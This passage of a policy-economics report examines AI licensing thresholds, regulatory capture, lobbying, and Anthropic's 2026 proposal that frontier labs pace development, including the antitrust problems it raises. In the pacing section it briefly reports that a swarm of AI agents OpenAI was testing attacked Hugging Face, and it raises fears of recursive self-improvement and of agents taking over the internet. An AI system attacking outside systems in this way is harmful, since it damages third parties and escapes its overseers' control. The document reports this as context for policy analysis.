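State laws can add to the cost. Maloy has said that the SAFE AI Act would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, as quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A large company can afford a specialist for every state. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, which would save both small and large developers money but remove any stronger protections in those laws.

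Some conditions are impossible to meet at any price. The Jayapal bill would require companies to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. Applied strictly, the rule would ban powerful open-weight models, which would remove one of the main limits on what developers of closed models can charge. Those developers would benefit far more from this than from a $50 million compliance cost.

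### Crossing a $500 million threshold

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also had a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. With a $500 million threshold, the company with $100 million in revenue pays nothing, and the most that any company could pay falls from half of its revenue to a tenth.

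A growing company still bears the full cost as soon as its revenue crosses the threshold. If it keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, its profit falls from almost $100 million at just under $500 million in revenue to about $50 million at just over $500 million. Its profit won't return to $100 million until its revenue reaches $750 million.

More generally, if the threshold is T, the yearly cost is F and the profit margin is m, the company is worse off than it was just below the line until its revenue passes

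T + F/m.

With a 10 per cent margin, that point is $1 billion. With a 40 per cent margin, it is $625 million.

A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $750 million in about seven months, so it would hardly alter its plans. One growing at 5 per cent a year would need more than eight years, so it might turn customers away to stay under the threshold.

The company could also sell itself to a developer that already has a compliance department. If the buyer can cover the new model at little extra cost, the sale saves up to $50 million a year, worth $500 million to an investor who wants a 10 per cent return. An exemption meant to help competitors grow could therefore lead some of them to sell to an incumbent just as they become serious rivals.

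The law could reduce this problem by increasing duties gradually as revenue rises. If compliance cost 10 cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, up to $50 million at $1 billion, the company with a 20 per cent margin would always make more by growing. This is easier to arrange for fees than for tests, since a regulator can't require part of a safety evaluation. But it could require fewer outside audits or pay for some of the testing.

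Jayapal's $1 billion threshold applies to a company's valuation rather than its revenue, so a start-up could cross it by raising money before it had a product to sell. The start-up would then need Congress's approval. Her framework seems likely to make start-ups avoid high valuations or look for an early buyer.

A developer's revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California AI safety bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, but it would miss a small one with a dangerous model.

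The July FRONTIER Act would have let its new office review and change the thresholds, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. That flexibility would have let the office respond to a dangerous small developer, but it would also have given every company near a threshold a reason to lobby the office.

### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides some of the best evidence on how compliance rules affect competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors.

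A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall drop and the rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

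Fixed costs may not be the main reason for these results. Websites can be liable for what their suppliers do with visitors' data, so some may have dropped small suppliers because they trusted Google's lawyers more. Something similar could happen in AI if business customers took a licence as a sign of quality but still chose the largest licensee as the safest option.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a bigger effect on smartphone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. But the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, so these results are better evidence about an AI law with no exemption for small businesses, such as one triggered by 10²⁵ operations, than about one that covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

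### The airline regulator that let nobody in

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit. He thought industries wanted government to keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes, as well as provide subsidies and help fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American airlines' routes and fares since 1938 without allowing a single new trunk airline (one that flew the main long-distance routes).

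The 1938 law didn't limit the number of airlines. It gave certificates to those already flying and told the board to admit others when the "public convenience and necessity" required it. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to start scheduled domestic service, and the board approved none. Existing airlines could oppose an application by arguing that the newcomer would take their passengers.

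Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, and they charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. But the regulated airlines didn't make large profits. They couldn't compete on fares, so they competed by adding flights and serving better meals, and by the early 1970s nearly half their seats were empty. Most of the rent that passengers paid went to flying those empty seats. Most of the large airlines still opposed deregulation, though United eventually supported it. Congress began to end the controls in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984.

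Like the 1938 law, the MONITOR Act and the Sanders–Casar bill leave the number of licences to an official's judgment. The grounds for refusing a licence could therefore matter more than the number. If the official may refuse because the country doesn't need another AI developer, existing developers can argue that there are already enough. If the official may refuse only on safety grounds, they have to argue that a rival's model is dangerous, which is harder to do without drawing attention to their own models. A right of appeal and published reasons for each refusal would also make it harder for a regulator to turn away 79 applicants in a row.

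Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the airlines lost. Most of the industry opposed ending the controls that had protected it, but Congress ended them after economists and politicians from both parties had publicised the cost to passengers.

### Testing for capture in AI policy

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a test for capture that requires more than showing that a rule helps a large company. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended that change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

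Carpenter and Moss also distinguish rules that keep competitors out from what they call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules they have to follow. Anthropic's October draft looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture. Hashim objects that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm from releasing it. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

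The draft doesn't meet the test for capture because policy hasn't changed. It shows what Anthropic asked for, but the company's motive is debatable. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. In June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models. A company with that experience might want a judge to make the decision even if it cared a great deal about safety.

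Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many AI companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The leading developers may be sincere about safety and still gain from rules that slow those rivals.

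Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to map capture in AI, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories from earlier research and media reports, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common categories were attempts to influence public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often went with them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

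Coding news coverage this way can show which tactics journalists report and which arguments accompany them. It can't show how common the tactics are, since private meetings rarely make the news and one scandal may produce a dozen articles. It also can't show that a tactic changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure the extent of capture. Some of what they count also falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, because a company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily changed the law or its enforcement.

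Their findings bear on the claim that AI companies want regulation as a barrier to entry. "Regulation stifles innovation" is an argument against rules. If the companies mainly wanted a licensing system that kept out competitors, more of their public arguments should have favoured one.

Kevin Wei and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 influence over academic research. These are informed opinions from a small group, and the study doesn't trace any particular rule to a company's efforts.

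### What the companies spend and what they oppose

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, though these disclosures cover only part of this effort. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3.1 million for the same years. Meta, which also lobbies on social media and many other issues, reported more than $26 million in 2025.

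These sums are tiny compared with the rents in the earlier examples. If four companies were competing for a licensing rent of $1 billion a year, they would spend a combined $750 million a year under the contest model from the first section. The companies may not expect such a rent, or influence may be cheap. We can't tell from the disclosures, because they list the issues a company lobbied on but not which side it took or how much it spent on each.

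They also leave out election spending. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

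The companies have mostly resisted actual bills. A month after Altman's testimony in 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, even though it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

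This is decent evidence that the leading companies have not been campaigning for a licensing cartel, but it doesn't show that licensing would hurt them. A company may fight a bill that costs it $50 million a year even if the bill would ruin a smaller rival, especially if it expects to beat that rival anyway. It may also oppose strict rules at first, then ask for mild ones once a law looks inevitable.

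A rule can be good even if large companies support it. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports Representative Sam Liccardo's observation that large AI developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside audits. Some developers may like audits because they can afford them, but that is no reason for safety advocates to withdraw their support.

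### Concentration without licensing

Frontier AI could end up with very few developers even if Congress does nothing. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with more customers can spread the training cost further. A company that also owns data centres or popular software can give its own model an advantage.

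Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should both keep the market open to competitors and set standards for the most capable models, because customers with few alternatives can't discipline a bad supplier by leaving. On this view, some concentration would have happened without licensing and shouldn't be attributed to it. But if they are right, a careless licensing scheme is also more dangerous, because a rule that removes one competitor does more damage in a market with only four or five serious competitors than in a market with fifty.

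The market is not yet a monopoly. Several companies were releasing frontier models in 2026, and open-weight developers were not far behind. Vipra and Korinek describe a tendency toward monopoly, which could take years to develop or could depend on whether training costs keep rising.

Without licensing, customers also have to judge for themselves whether a model is safe. A hospital that can't test models will probably choose a famous developer. If a public regulator had approved a smaller company's model, the hospital would have some reason to consider it. Licensing helps newcomers in this way only if they can afford to apply and the regulator's approval is evidence that a model is safe.

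The government has intervened even without a licensing law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and asked OpenAI to limit its new models to approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach.

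Informal control of this kind favors companies with good access to the White House. A start-up has no application form or deadline to rely on, and it may not know whom to call, while OpenAI and Anthropic have staff in Washington who can negotiate. A licensing law with published criteria would reduce that advantage, even if its fixed costs gave large companies a different one.

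## The 2026 proposal that leading labs slow down together

The licensing bills would let the government decide when a developer may proceed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers also agree on a pace among themselves. Several rivals backed him within a day. Critics said he was asking permission to form a cartel.

### The essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of research on controlling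 AI could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training.

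Amodei's essay says the most effective method was to regulate every American frontier developer, including the unwilling. It also concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote, quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Many readers noticed only the waivers, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the essay as a request for an antitrust waiver.

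OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also supportive, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* These statements did not amount to a pact. Altman said a day later that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption, and Nadella warned against control by "a handful of entities". President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* said the plan would use "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

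David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded on 13 September in a post quoted by Townhall (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He had made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

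### Would a slowdown restrict output?

The cartel argument is that today's leading labs are acting out of self-interest when they ask for a joint slowdown, because a slowdown restricts output, which raises their profits.

Whether a slowdown restricts output depends on what companies would do less of, and nobody has settled that. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "pacing" has no agreed meaning, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want.

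One detailed version of the proposal would probably increase sales, whereas a normal cartel sells less and charges more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In its hypothetical example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Cutting the research share to 19 per cent lets the customer share rise to 51 per cent. The company could then serve about 2.7 times as much and cut its prices by up to 63 per cent without losing revenue.

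Customers also care about quality, though. If next year's model would have done a job that this year's can't, delaying it leaves them worse off even if they use more of the old one. So this kind of slowdown restricts improvement, and anyone making the cartel argument has to explain how restricting improvement raises profits.

It could do so by saving money on research. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut their spending to $6 billion, neither falls behind the other, and each saves $4 billion a year without raising prices. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* says slower development could save Anthropic billions in training costs but might let rivals narrow the company's lead.

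That second effect could be expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was complaining about delays to finished models, which use up those months. Slowing work on the next models might instead lengthen that period, but only if competitors slow down too.

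### What happens to a four-month lead

Open-weight models are among the nearest competitors to the closed American models, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind. If the leaders slowed to half speed and the followers kept their old pace, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after eight months. If the leaders stopped completely, it would disappear after four months.

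Followers might slow down too, because some of them learn from the leaders. One way they do this is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

The leaders' advantage would shrink even over followers that only copy them. If followers always match what the leaders had four months earlier, then after four months at half speed the leaders are ahead by only what used to be two months of progress. The followers never catch up, but customers have less reason to pay extra for the leading model.

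A rule that also holds followers to half speed has the opposite effect, because they stay just as far behind the leaders and take twice as long to cover that distance.

| Situation after eight months | Leaders' advantage, in months of progress at the old pace | Time before followers match the leaders' newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 4 | 4 months |
| Leaders at half speed, followers at full speed | 0 | None |
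| Leaders at half speed, followers copy them | 2 | 4 months |
| Everyone at half speed | 4 | 8 months |

The cartel argument is strongest in the last row, where each new model stays unmatched for eight months instead of four. The leaders would still compete with each other during those months, so their profits would not necessarily double. Without some restraint on followers, a slowdown looks like a poor investment for the companies asking for it.

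The measures that affect trailing developers are therefore the most relevant to whether Anthropic would profit. Amodei wants regulation to cover all American frontier companies, and he supports tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, while saying that it has never sought a ban on open-weight models, as Willison reports. All three measures would help preserve Anthropic's lead. They would also stop less careful developers from overtaking it during a slowdown, so someone who cared only about safety might ask for the same measures.

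The leaders' interests also differ. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his essay. Freezing the companies' current ranking would suit Anthropic better than xAI. Musk's endorsement is therefore easier to explain if the proposal is a ceiling that lets followers catch up than if it is a plan to freeze the ranking. But the endorsement was only three words long, and he may simply have agreed about the danger.

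Even if Anthropic did stand to profit, the last step of the argument would not follow. A company can gain from a precaution it sincerely thinks necessary, as a maker of fire doors gains from fire regulations. Knowing its motives also doesn't establish whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Motive is more relevant when the evidence is private. Sacks wrote that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and anyone in that position has to decide how far to trust companies with money at stake. That decision matters less when there is independent evidence.

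### Why one company may not slow down alone

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a reason why the two leaders don't just slow down, as Sacks told them to, even if the danger is real: a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had said much the same in a July letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier, because each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

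In a simple example, companies A and B each make $10 billion a year in profit when neither is pulling ahead. If one races while the other slows, the racer takes $4 billion of the other's profit. Racing also raises the chance of a serious accident that would hurt both companies. Each company that races adds $3 billion to each company's expected yearly loss from accidents. The table shows their yearly profits after expected accident losses, in billions of dollars.

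| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| A races | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by racing, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and earn $4 billion, when they could have earned $10 billion by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two companies can sincerely want a slowdown and still not start one.

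Sacks replies to this in his post that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably, and that slowing down would earn the companies goodwill. Suppose these things cost a racing company $2 billion a year. Racing then brings in $9 billion instead of $11 billion if the other company slows down, and $2 billion instead of $4 billion if it races. Slowing down is now better in both cases, so the companies don't need an agreement. With these numbers, any cost above $1 billion has the same effect.

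So the two sides disagree partly about how much a reckless company would have to pay. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but not enough on its own. He quotes a follow-up essay from November in which Amodei says that regulation should add to liability without weakening it, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting an approval process that replaced product liability.

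Sacks could also have made more of there being only two leaders. In the table, a company that breaks ranks gains $1 billion in the first year. Once the other company starts racing too, both earn $6 billion a year less than before. The prospect of that loss could keep both of them slow for years without a written pact, but only if each could see what the other was doing and neither could win a permanent lead by moving first. Recursive self-improvement makes the second condition doubtful, because a head start of a few months might keep growing.

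Other developers also complicate the proposal. Sacks dismissed them as not "even at the frontier", yet he told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development. He may have meant that the leaders could keep their lead through a modest slowdown but not a complete stop. With a four-month lead, even a modest slowdown would have to be fairly short.

OpenAI showed that a company can stop alone for a while when it paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026. Rodriguez calls the decision expensive and admirable, but says that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under its safety framework, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards, as one would expect from the payoff table.

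### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a common alliance behind regulation, which he named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they made more money when their legal competitors were closed. Yandle thought regulations last longest when they have both kinds of supporter.

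In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. The theory predicts that the two will agree on the need for limits but disagree over the terms. Campaigners would favour terms that place a heavy burden on the leading developers, while the developers would favour terms that mainly burden others.

Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose group had published its own pacing plans, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal.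 He thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

The disagreement doesn't prove that Amodei is a bootlegger, since he could honestly think a pause would let China win. Baptists and bootleggers are also harder to tell apart here than in Yandle's example, because many people warning about AI work for the companies that would be regulated, and some presumably own shares in them. Yandle's theory explains how a ban on Sunday alcohol sales gets passed, but it doesn't cover how much harm Sunday drinking does.

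### When an agreement breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A company that slows down on its own hasn't agreed to anything, so Sacks is right that it needs no permission. But a joint slowdown would involve an agreement, which Section 1 could prohibit.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore never consider the safety argument. Serving more customers with existing models wouldn't necessarily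 protect the labs because, as Holland & Knight explain, limits on the quality or pace of production can count as limits on output.

The companies could still lose under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on price competition between members by telling the Supreme Court that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company that guessed wrong could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

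The legal risk also depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that others then pause work on similar models. Felstead considers several versions of this scheme and finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that can order pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make it more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

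An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government in advance, they are generally liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could use the Act to jointly study dangerous behaviour in their models. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would. Holland & Knight describe the Act's protection as partial.

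Weaker forms of government mediation don't remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and said that approval from government employees would have given them no immunity. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could say when they would tolerate a joint pause, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

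Felstead says the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption and would allow only a narrow one with conditions against ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are harsher and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

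Like a pollution quota, a statute would make a joint restriction legal without settling who profits from it. A waiver would let the companies choose the pace that suited them best, whereas under a statute Congress or an agency would choose it, the public could see the reasons, and the government could tax the proceeds.

### Who checks the companies

The first step of Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators, and he names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

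METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. The magazine is suspicious of this claim, but METR could take no fees from AI companies and still receive grants from a foundation connected to one of them. The marriage and Karnofsky's job are matters of public record. The two organisations' accounts should show whether Open Philanthropy has given METR money, and how much, but the magazine gives no amount. A small grant from years ago would be a much weaker tie than a large one that METR needed to renew.

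If METR were too lenient with Anthropic, Anthropic's models would be less safe than they seemed. METR could also protect Anthropic's lead by being too strict with competitors. Sacks fairly objects to using the companies' own evaluators to "police competitors". A government could address this by assigning evaluators itself and excluding any with close ties to a rival of the company under inspection.

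Direct payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A firm earning $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to upset it. Company auditors have the same problem, which is why the law restricts what other work they may do for the companies they audit. Paying evaluators from a levy on all developers would make them less dependent on the developers they evaluate.

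Independent evaluators are of limited use without authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. OpenAI released Astra despite its testers' doubts, which supports Karpf's point. Evaluators who can only report might still help, because each company in the two-company game needs to know whether the other has slowed down.

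### Telling precaution from rent-seeking

A company's statements about safety are weak evidence of its motives, because a company seeking a rent would make the same statements. Better evidence comes from choices that would hurt a rent-seeker more than they would hurt a company worried about danger.

One way to distinguish safety concerns from commercial interest is to look at how a company's preferred limit responds to evidence. In the compute market described earlier, the cap that earned permit holders the most was the same however dangerous compute was. A company that asked for looser limits after reassuring tests and tighter ones after alarming tests would be behaving differently from those permit holders. Amodei has changed his mind in one direction, toward slowing down. He writes that pausing or slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling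 AI from the weak models of the time, but that slowing it is worthwhile now. But Anthropic also went from being behind OpenAI in 2023 to being ahead by 2026, so his change of mind could reflect either safety concerns or commercial interest.

A company's support for an auction or a tax would also help show whether it is sincere, since either would take away much of the rent. So would its support for an expiry date that required Congress to review the evidence again before renewing a limit. But a rich company might like an auction that poorer rivals couldn't afford, and a sincere one might oppose an early expiry date if it expected the danger to grow.

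Amodei's position on liability counts in his favour. A company using a mild safety law to protect itself would want the law to shield it from lawsuits and from stricter state rules, and he has argued against both shields. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was less clear-cut, because it would have stopped state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Supporting strict terms also carries little risk when the president has promised to resist the law.

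Actions are harder to fake than statements. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Amodei says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. Karpf thinks that Amodei would have delayed Anthropic's sale of shares if he were worried enough. A company's failure to slow down on its own is weaker evidence of insincerity, because under the payoffs in the table even a sincere company has a reason to keep racing.

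The most useful test of whether rent-seeking explains Anthropic's position would be its support for a limit that shrank its own lead. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might shrink that lead if slower companies could keep catching up, since it would first restrict the companies closest to self-improvement. A uniform limit on growth would keep the leader in front. If Anthropic fell behind and still supported a growth limit that would keep it behind, rent-seeking would be a poor explanation.

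## Compute permits sold at auction

A company that wanted a slowdown only for the scarcity rent would have little reason to support a plan that charged it the full value of every permit. Plan A, a policy scenario published in July 2026, would sell compute permits to the highest bidder and pay the money to citizens. That January, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi had proposed giving large users of compute free permits and letting them sell any they didn't need. No government has adopted either idea, so they can be judged only from their texts, simple models and the record of older permit schemes.

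### Plan A's permits and dividend

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the chip supply, audit every data centre and require developers to share their research.

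The countries in the deal also cap their production of robots and compute. The cap allows fourfold growth a year, which is loose by ordinary standards. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, describe a slower limit for compute of one doubling a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and compute equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies bid for permits to build and may then trade them.

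Most of the permit revenue goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Paying about 270 million adults in 2032 would cost roughly $12 trillion, more than twice what the federal government now collects in a year. That equals the revenue from about 60 million robot permits at the scenario's price of about $200,000 each.

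These sums depend on an enormous economic boom. Mowshowitz considers the projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. The permit scheme probably could survive it, because any binding cap creates some rent. But the dividend might then be hundreds of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands.

A permit to build also doesn't cover existing machines. If companies needed no permits for their old chips, those chips would gain value when the cap began, as existing data centres do when a county bans new ones. Suppose that in the compute market from the first section, old chips supply 60 of the 120 billion hours allowed. Their owners would collect half the rent, $120 billion, and the treasury would get the other half. If total compute quadrupled every year, old chips would supply a quarter of it after one year and a sixteenth after two. With slower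 growth, the government might need to charge for old chips too.

### A tax on machines plus a basic income

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways of sharing income once machines can do nearly all work. It finds that Plan A's permits amount to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income that varies with the permit revenue. The scheme reduces income inequality, but a small group still owns the machines.

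Suppose all income comes from machines and averages $100,000 a person. One person owns enough machines to earn $1 million, and another owns none. If the government takes half of all machine income and shares it equally, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. The owner ends up with $550,000 and the other person with $50,000. This halves the gap between them, but the owner keeps the machines and any influence that comes with them. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to use some of that influence to make the basic income grow more slowly than their own earnings.

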